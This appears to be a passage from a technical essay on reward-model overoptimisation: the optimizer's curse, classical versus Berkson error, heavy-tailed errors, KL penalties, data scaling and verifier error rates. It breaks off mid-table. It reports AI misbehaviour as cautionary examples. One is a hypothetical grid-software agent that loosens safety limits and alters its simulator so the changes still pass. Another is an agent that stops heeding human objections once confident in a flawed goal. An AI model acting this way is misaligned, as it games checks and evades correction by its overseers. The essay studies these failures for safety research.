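The general formula uses the reliability of the scores, λ, which is the share of their variance that comes from true reward. In the example λ is 1/2. Let V be the variance of the errors, and let m_N be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The scores then have variance V/(1 − λ), so the highest of N scores lies m_N × √(V/(1 − λ)) above the average score, and a fraction 1 − λ of that distance is error. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System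 Engineering*, applies to best-of-N sampling:

average error on the chosen output = m_N × √(V(1 − λ))

With V = 1 and 100 outputs, the error is 2.51 when the outputs are equally good (λ = 0), 1.77 when λ is 0.5 and 0.79 when λ is 0.9. The formula assumes normal distributions, and errors more prone to extreme values than that can make up a larger share of the highest scores.

Overvaluing the chosen output is different from choosing the wrong one. In the example with 100 outputs, the truly best output has an average true reward of 2.51. The highest score, 3.55, exceeds the chosen output's true reward by 1.77 and the best available true reward by 1.04. Picking the output with the highest score instead of the truly best one loses 0.73 in true reward. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that this loss always equals the first gap minus the second. The paper also compares ways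 of correcting the estimate in simulations, where none was best for every purpose. When the options differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate did best. When they were similar, choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another worked better.

The optimizer's curse comes from errors that differ between options, not from errors they all share. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an overestimated option. If the two estimates always err together, the chosen one is too high only 50% of the time. So for best-of-N, the errors that matter are those that differ between answers to the same prompt.

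Averaging several judges' scores does not remove the errors they share. In Arbuzov's model, averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, although it cuts random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's. If all twelve AI judges on a panel overrate flattery, the flattering answer still tends to get the highest average score.

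### When some scores are noisier than others

So far every score has been equally noisy. When noise varies, selection favours the outputs with the noisiest scores. In Yudkowsky's example, five of ten actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

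The highest estimate among the five good actions averages about $12, and the highest among the five bad ones averages about $96. An agent that picks the highest estimate therefore chooses a bad action about 90% of the time. Here the curse does lead to bad decisions, because the estimates are not equally reliable.

Scoring an answer accurately can make it less likely to be chosen. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, where one bidder knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, a correctly scored answer rarely beats nine equally good answers with noisy scores.

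Yudkowsky uses the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect and Goodhart's law. An agent that optimises a score as a stand-in for human values tends to find the places where the score is too high, even though it is not looking for errors. He also applies this to gradual optimisation. An algorithm that improves a policy through small steps that raise the score never lists its options and picks the best, but it still searches a large space and amplifies upward errors. A more powerful agent searches more of that space, so it can find rarer and smaller flaws in the score.

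### Balanced given the truth, or balanced given the score

The derivation above assumed that errors average zero among outputs with the same true reward. Statisticians call this classical measurement error:

score = true reward + noise, where the noise is independent of the true reward

A reward model usually gives the same output the same score every time, so "noise" here means variation in scores between outputs of equal merit. For example, one output might score too high because it is long, and another too low because its format is unusual.

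The alternative is that errors average zero among outputs with the same score. This is Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950:

true reward = score + noise, where the noise is independent of the score

*Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health study that assigns each worker the average chemical exposure for their type of job. Some workers had more exposure than their assigned average and some had less, but the errors cancel among workers assigned the same average. A reward model would also have Berkson error if it could distinguish only broad types of answer and gave each answer the average true reward for its type.

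The inequality e(c) ≥ e(b) holds under both classical and Berkson error. Under classical error, the error on the truly best output averages zero, so the error on the chosen output averages zero or more. Under Berkson error, the error on the chosen output averages zero, so the highest score is accurate on average. The error on the truly best output then averages zero or less, so the scorer undervalues the best outputs.

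A reward model can also make both kinds of mistake at once. Suppose people care about an answer's accuracy and originality, and three scorers all measure accuracy. The first also rewards length, which people don't care about, the second misses originality, and the third does both. For the first scorer, I assume instead that people care only about accuracy, so that its error is purely classical. The table below gives the average results for 100 outputs when accuracy, originality and length are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.

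| What people value | What the scorer rewards | Output | Score | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy and length (classical error) | Highest-scoring | 3.55 | 1.77 | +1.77 |
| | | Truly best | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Accuracy and originality | Accuracy (Berkson error) | Highest-scoring | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| | | Truly best | 1.77 | 3.55 | −1.77 |
| Accuracy and originality | Accuracy and length (both) | Highest-scoring | 3.55 | 1.77 | +1.77 |
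| | | Truly best | 1.77 | 3.55 | −1.77 |

In all three cases, the errors on an arbitrary output are symmetric around zero. Whether the scorer overvalues the chosen output depends on whether its scores respond to something people don't value. Most reward models probably resemble the last case, since they miss some of what people want and reward some things people don't.

### Errors cannot balance in both senses

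A scorer that makes errors cannot have them average zero both at every true reward and at every score. Suppose it did, and suppose that scores and true rewards have finite variance. If errors average zero at every true reward, then E[e × r*] = 0, because the errors cancel within each group of outputs with the same r*. If they also average zero at every score, then E[e × r̂] = 0 for the same reason. But e = r̂ − r*, so

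E[e²] = E[e × r̂] − E[e × r*] = 0

A square is never negative, so the average of e² can be zero only if e is always zero. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015) derive the same fact for estimates in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*. If an estimate is unbiased given the true value and also equals the expected true value given the data, it must have no error.

The same argument works for how often errors are positive or negative. Let sgn(e) be +1 for an overvaluation, −1 for an undervaluation and 0 for a correct score. If overvaluations were as common as undervaluations at every true reward and at every score, the steps above would give

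E[sgn(e) × (σ(r̂) − σ(r*))] = 0

where σ is the sigmoid function. Since σ always rises, the product inside the brackets is positive whenever there is an error in either direction, so the average can be zero only if there are no errors. This version needs no assumption about variance, because σ stays between 0 and 1.

The claim that reward models overvalue and undervalue equally often is therefore incomplete. It could be true among outputs with the same true reward or among outputs with the same score, but not both. Both can be nearly true if true rewards vary far more than errors do. For example, with classical error and a reliability of 0.99, error makes up only 1% of the chosen output's lead over the average score.

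A verifier that makes errors and can only answer 0 or 1 meets neither condition, because any error on a correct output undervalues it and any error on an accepted output overvalues it. A verifier that gives probabilities meets the second condition if 70% of the answers it scores 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score.

Armstrong's symmetric prior is of the Berkson type because it balances the errors at each score. Selecting a policy by its score therefore gives no information about the sign of its error, so under this prior, one should maximise the proxy.

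*Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that scores vary more than the truth under classical error and less under Berkson error. Adopting Armstrong's prior for a reward model therefore also means assuming that true rewards are more spread out than scores, and that the truly best outputs score too low. This assumption would be reasonable for a scorer that misses some of what people value but rewards nothing else, but it fits poorly for one that gives extra credit for length or flattery.

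### Shrinking the scores

One reader of Gelman's post was puzzled that the optimizer's curse could exist, then realized that the estimates are noisy measurements the agent has not yet combined with what it knows about options in general. If each estimate were instead the expected value of an option given everything the agent knows, the chosen option should on average be worth its estimate.

Bayes' theorem does the combining. If true rewards and classical errors are both normal, and errors average zero, the expected true reward given a score is

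λ × score + (1 − λ) × average true reward

This is called shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the average. In the worked example, with λ = 1/2 and an average of 0, it halves each score. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs then has an average shrunken score of 1.77, equal to its average true reward. As *A Bayesian Spatial Berkson error approach to estimate small area opioid mortality* (2023) points out, the result has the form of a Berkson model even though the original error was classical. But shrinkage undervalues the truly best output, which has a true reward of 2.51 and an average shrunken score of only 1.25.

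Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-100 returns the same output. Shrinking the scores changes the choice only if some shrink more than others. In Yudkowsky's example, the ten actions are worth −$5 on average with a standard deviation of $15. An agent with a normal prior with the same mean and standard deviation would shrink an estimate of $96 for one of the noisy actions to about −$3, but an estimate of $12 for one of the others only to about $11.70, so it would pick a good action.

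The difficulty is knowing the prior. Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, then asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions of its instructions, scores them on a small set of tasks, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. They also measured accuracy on 600 separate tasks, which served as the true reward. With 16 tasks for selection, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the 600 tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

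In some runs, the reported gain reflected no real improvement. When a model started from instructions that were already good and selected on 16 tasks, the reported gains were 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 at classifying banking queries, but real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

A loop can also overvalue the changes it keeps when it tests only one at a time. In Hu and Tang's example, a change lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measurement is unbiased, but the loop keeps the change only if the measurement shows an improvement, and in those cases it is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A filter that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold has the same effect.

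In individual rounds with 16 selection tasks, the winners' measured advantage over the other proposals was too high by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage brought the average to within 0.6 points of the real figure. But over whole runs, a rule that used shrinkage to decide which changes to accept finished 2.1 points below the rule of keeping whatever scored best, though that difference could be due to chance. Checking the first and last versions on 64 fresh tasks was a better way to measure a loop's real gain, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

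### Why a calibration fails on new outputs

Reward models plausibly have Berkson error without any correction. A model trained to predict true reward as accurately as possible learns to score each output at the average true reward of the outputs it cannot distinguish from that one. On outputs like those in its training data, its errors should then average zero at each score, as Armstrong's prior requires.

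But the right amount of shrinkage depends on the outputs. Boe and colleagues warn that a calibration learned in one study carries over to another only if the true values and the other relevant variables have the same joint distribution in both. Suppose a developer learns from ordinary outputs that λ is 1/2, and so halves every score. On new outputs, either of two things might have changed:

| | Standard deviation of true reward | Standard deviation of error | Best score of 100 | Score after halving | True reward | Remaining error |
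|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards vary less | 0.5 | 1 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 0.56 | +0.84 |
| Errors vary less | 1 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 2.24 | −0.84 |

The calibration now overvalues the chosen output in one case and undervalues it in the other. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so the developer cannot tell which case applies without measuring some true rewards.

Best-of-N selects outputs only by their score, so it does not by itself change how score and true reward are related. If a calibration is right for a given prompt at every score, it remains right for the winner. But winners have unusually high scores, and the calibration data may contain few outputs that scored as high. Training a policy is riskier because the policy can learn to produce kinds of output that the calibration data did not contain.

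Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a model with small typical errors can still badly overestimate the option it ranks highest. In a version of their example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99 and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on doses between 0 and 1 fits a straight line through the origin. The line is typically off by only about 6, but it predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, so the analyst picks that dose and gets a benefit of 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data as a check gives the same line and the same overestimate. Hu and Tang's loops produced overstated gains because each version was scored on few tasks, so more tasks helped. More data of the same kind does not help here, because the error comes from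 fitting a straight line to a benefit that suddenly drops.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations so that as many as possible find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used the same models to choose assignments and to estimate the benefit. The estimated employment gains were around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% that studies of real refugees had reported. This method would therefore have reported large gains whether or not they were real, though the simulation does not show that the gains in the real studies were false. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model and reported the benefit of optimising against it, 53 relied on a model in this way.

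Yudkowsky expects the same problem for an agent that treats its score as uncertain. Such an agent could avoid actions whose value it is unsure of, which would protect it from errors it knows it might be making. But suppose its designers told it to learn what people value by studying human brains, and defined "value" badly. At first the agent is uncertain and listens when people object. Once it understands brains well, it is confident that the definition favours giving everyone heroin, and it no longer learns anything new from the objections. It has correctly resolved its uncertainty about the definition, but the definition is still as far from what people want as it was at the start.

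## When does overvaluing the chosen output make the true result worse?

Overvaluing the chosen output does not by itself make the true result worse. In the earlier example with independent, normal true rewards and errors, the highest score was on average twice the chosen output's true reward, yet comparing more outputs still raised that true reward.

The true reward is the score minus the error, so more optimisation raises the true reward as long as the error grows by less than the score. The true reward stays the same if the two grow equally, and falls if the error grows by more.

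Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for best-of-N. They rank the outputs a policy might give to a prompt by their scores, and write Q(u) for the average true reward at percentile u. The average true reward of the chosen output is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

The factor N u^(N−1) describes where in the ranking the winner comes from. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, that is, only if some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

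Suppose Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, but the top 1% of outputs exploit a flaw in the scorer and are worth 0. A random output is worth 0.49 on average. Best-of-10 raises this average to 0.81, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.36, and best-of-1,000 lowers it to almost 0.

### Light and heavy tails

If errors are independent of true reward, selecting for a high score never does worse on average than choosing at random. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) leaves the proof as an exercise. How much better selection does than random choice depends on how often very large errors occur.

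A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of the values that are at least 4 standard deviations above its mean are at least 5 standard deviations above it. If errors are normally distributed, an output is therefore more likely to reach a very high score through a fairly high true reward and a fairly large error than through an enormous error alone. If errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error alone is more likely.

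The invented example below shows the difference. In it, half of all outputs are correct (true reward 1) and half are wrong (true reward 0). Each cell gives the share of correct outputs among those with a given score.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
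| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 75% | 68% | 60% | 52% |

All three distributions are symmetric around zero, so a developer cannot tell from a symmetric prior which row applies. The size of the overvaluation doesn't help either, because an output that scores 10 is overvalued by 9.0 to 9.4 on average in every row. That output is almost certainly correct in the top row but only slightly more likely than not to be correct in the bottom row.

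Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever true rewards are bounded and errors are independent. As N grows, the true reward of the chosen output approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors. In their simulations with N up to 512, the true reward always rose and then fell when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall, so a true reward that has only risen so far may still fall at larger N.

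Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for true rewards with no upper limit. If errors are independent of the true reward and their tails are lighter than any exponential, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true reward without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than true rewards, the expected true reward returns to its average before selection, so the result is no worse than not optimising. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

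### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues show that the usual KL penalty can fail to prevent catastrophic Goodhart when scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the starting policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that produced outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produced outputs scoring above a million in 0.001% of cases, the average would again rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003. The true reward would hardly change, because 99.999% of the outputs would be unchanged. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 would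 allow the average to rise by at most about 0.02.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still raise the true reward. They also prove that if errors and true rewards are light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

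To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama.

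Starling's scores had a slight right skew on random tokens and a left skew on Llama's more realistic text, where extreme scores were more often low than high. These skews don't establish the direction of the errors, because true rewards may be skewed too. The weight of the tails is somewhat more informative, since light-tailed scores normally imply light-tailed errors.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to create heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves every ranking unchanged, so best-of-N would choose the same outputs. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty became unstable, and higher training scores no longer reliably meant higher scores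 from a stronger reward model used as a stand-in for the true reward.

### When errors depend on quality

The reassuring results for light tails also require errors to be independent of true reward. Suppose again that half of all outputs are correct and half are wrong, with normal errors that average zero in both groups. This time, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs and 2 for wrong ones. Among outputs that score 1, 69% are correct. The share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. It falls so low because a wrong output needs an error only 2.5 standard deviations above zero to score 5, while a correct one needs an error 4 standard deviations above zero.

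Heavy selection can do worse than picking at random even when errors are symmetric and light-tailed at every level of true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of true reward, the very highest scores come almost entirely from outputs at that level. Yudkowsky's agent chose bad actions for the same reason, since the estimates for those actions were the noisiest. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, selection eventually did harm even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

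In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the expected true reward merely levels off at high scores. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost every output that scores 8 has a true reward below 1. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the expected true reward, but it should be 1, because the better outputs in this range need a smaller error to reach a high score.

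Whether real errors behave like this depends on the task. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* predicts that complicated plans will have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, which would link errors to true reward. But some excellent outputs are easy to evaluate, such as formal proofs that a computer can check.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models for this problem on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt that could be marked right or wrong. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average. All six exceptions were in code generation. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two samples and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three other models did best with a single sample, so any selection lowered accuracy. By 32 samples, Nemotron-340B had lost 7.6 points, Starling-7B 16.5 and InternLM2-7B 17.1. If this Starling is the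 model that Kwa and colleagues tested, its light-tailed scores did not prevent the loss.

This suggests that true reward rarely falls at modest levels of selection but can fall severely on particular tasks. It may not be possible to predict these falls from the scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes using the shape of the upper tail of the scores to decide how aggressively to select. Gui and colleagues tried a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, but it predicted where limiting N would help no better than chance.

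### What the score leaves out

A score can also do harm by omitting something people value. The scorer in the earlier example measured accuracy but not originality. Those two qualities were independent, so selecting for accuracy left originality at its average. If they compete for the same resources, selecting for accuracy can push originality below its average.

Suppose that the true reward of an answer is its detail plus its clarity, and that the score counts only detail. Limited space and effort impose the constraint

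detail² + clarity² ≤ 100

The table follows an optimiser that increases detail and leaves clarity as high as the constraint allows.

| Detail (score) | Clarity | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 9.80 | 11.80 | −9.80 |
| 5.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 | −8.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | −7.07 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 | −4.36 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Raising detail from 2 to 3 lowers clarity by only 0.26, but raising it from 9 to 10 eliminates the remaining 4.36. The true reward therefore rises until detail and clarity are equal, then falls below where it started.

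The score never overvalues an answer in this example, and it is exactly right about the worst answer in the table. The true reward falls when the error rises by more than the score does. Between a detail of 2 and 7.07, the error rises by 2.73 and the score by 5.07, so the true reward improves. From 7.07 to 10, the error rises by 7.07 and the score by 2.93, so the true reward gets worse.

The example simplifies one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) about a system that recommends content. The system's designer cares about four things, including advertising revenue and community well-being, but the score covers only two. In the paper's general model, people want more of every feature, and more of one eventually means less of another. As in Neth's model, optimisation that settles on a final state leaves every omitted feature at its minimum, and the damage depends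 on how low that is. If each feature brings diminishing benefit for the resources it uses, and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimisation eventually makes the true reward arbitrarily low, whichever features the score includes.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the paper's model rules out improvements that require no tradeoff. Someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to a bed and be better off in every way. Similarly, a poorly trained policy may be able to write answers that are both clearer and more detailed. Features the reward omits should then start to get worse only after such improvements run out.

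In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain why true reward can rise and then fall as the score increases. They represent each policy as a point in a many-sided shape, positioned according to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. True reward and score each increase in a fixed direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the direction of the score at first raises both. When the policy reaches a wall of the shape, it can raise the score further only by moving along the wall, which may lower true reward. Each further wall forces another change of direction, which may do the same. In their experiments on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on the environments they chose, but it shows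 that a decline is neither rare nor inevitable.

### How the gain depends on data

In their 2022 experiment with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller ones they optimised against had 3 million to 3 billion. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true reward followed

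best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. When d is small, the best-of-N gain is close to αd, so it grows with the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and disappears when the KL divergence reaches 25. They chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and so a later and higher peak.

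Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because then the true reward would keep rising with the score. They mainly blame outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors depended on true reward, but note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

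Checking a reward model on familiar outputs may not reveal this weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough average error on test data guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of test error, a reward model can achieve that level on some realistic data distributions and still produce a bad policy. Penalizing movement away from the starting policy does not remove the problem.

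More training data helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The scorer learns from M comparisons, and the policy has a KL budget of K. The gain in true reward is then at most

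σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits, one from the KL divergence and one from the number of comparisons. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of 2pM normal draws is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above average, and the comparisons give no information about any other response. Aouad and colleagues also construct a scorer that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

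They conclude that the KL budget K should grow in line with log(pM), where p is the share of responses relevant to each prompt and M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and raising the KL budget above 7.6 does not increase that limit. With 10 million comparisons, the limit is 4.9 standard deviations.

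This theory explains why gains stop growing, but not why they shrink. The scorer in the construction scores each response at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Its errors are therefore of the Berkson type, so selection does not make it overvalue the chosen response on average, and increasing the budget does no harm. The gain stops growing only because the comparisons contain too little information.

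Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested these scorers on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-N reached for any N. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%.

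For the smallest scorer, a curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation, so its results don't show whether the square root is needed. For the two larger scorers, √(log M) fit better, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels and when the sampled responses were reweighted to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

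The results are good evidence that each further gain takes many times more data. They are weaker evidence about harm, because Aouad and colleagues recorded only the peak for each scorer. Finding that peak required the true reward, which a developer would not have. The researchers also leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### When the starting point is better than average

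When errors are independent and heavy-tailed, true reward falls back to the starting policy's average. Falling to the average of everything a powerful agent could bring about might be far worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with a robot. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does nothing. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and people would probably value the result much less than the world as it is.

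One analysis defines a catastrophe as a true reward below a safety threshold, which lies between the value of uninformed behaviour and the lower value of optimising an arbitrary reward. It finds that a highly capable agent can maximise a score without catastrophe only if the score reveals at least D/a bits about the true reward. Here, D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of optimising an arbitrary reward approaches zero, and a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The bound divides by a because the agent needs safe alternatives that it can reach.

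Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary reward is worth about 0.001, counting half a standard deviation of its variation. D is then about 4 bits. If no outcome can be reached with a probability above one in a million, the score must carry about 4 million bits of information about the true reward. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome of a long-running agent's work could take terabytes.

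They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could forbid this trick but could not list every such trick in advance.

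The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome gives no information about another. Reward models are useful because that assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement stays large if every outcome in a group is about equally hard to reach. But the rewards of different groups are still independent, so the extension does not cover a reward model that learns a general principle and applies it to unfamiliar outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the score.

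Even a poor score can help when optimisation is weaker. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any amount of information above zero, some score carrying no more than that amount improves on uninformed behaviour if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

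## Which way do reward models, AI judges and automatic checkers err when measured?

We can derive the consequences of a given pattern of errors from theory, but we have to measure a real scorer to learn which pattern it has. Researchers usually take a fixed set of outputs, establish which are correct, and compare those labels with the scorer's verdicts. This requires a checkable true reward, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and other tasks with right and wrong answers. Reward models trained on human preferences in open conversation are harder to test because their scores have no natural zero.

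### Error rates and error counts

Whether a yes-or-no verifier makes more false positives or more false negatives depends on both its error rates and the share of outputs that are correct. If it misjudges 20% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, it makes 180 false positives and 20 false negatives when 100 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the reverse when 900 are.

Studies report the direction of errors in several easily confused ways. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines a judge's leniency as the share of its errors that are false positives. By that measure, the verifier above has a leniency of 90% when 100 outputs are correct and 10% when 900 are correct.

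Other studies report what share of a checker's rejections were mistakes. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined about 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, can be much lower. Suppose a checker accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 200, of which 77 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected only about 9% of the correct answers.

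Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Beyond Consensus* of how base rates can hide a strong tendency. They had AI systems write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and asked 14 language models to judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts supplied the true labels. Most of the 14 models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

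Only about 7.5% of the feedback items were invalid, so the error counts look much more balanced than the error rates. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid items and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones would make about 56 false positives and 37 false negatives per 1,000 items. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of invalid items and accepted 83.8% of valid ones. At those rates it would make about 35 false positives and 150 false negatives per 1,000 items, so most of its errors would be undervaluations, even though it was wrong about a larger share of the invalid items than of the valid ones.

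Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. On these data, a judge that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate, compared with about 91% for the more lenient judge and about 82% for Gemini, as calculated from their rates.

### Moving the threshold

A numerical scorer becomes a yes-or-no verifier when someone chooses a threshold and accepts everything above it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong outputs accepted but increases the number of correct outputs rejected, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 1 for correct outputs and −1 for wrong ones.

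| Accept scores above | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |

The scores and their ranking are the same in every row. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two judges at their default thresholds therefore compares arbitrary points on two different curves. One judge can be more sensitive than another at the default settings and still be worse at every matched setting.

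This affects how to read the measurements by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They converted the continuous scores of three reward models into yes-or-no rewards by counting every positive score as an acceptance. To estimate the error rates, they took correct answers and corrupted half of them, changing numbers in the mathematics answers and adding bugs to the programs.

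| Reward model | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
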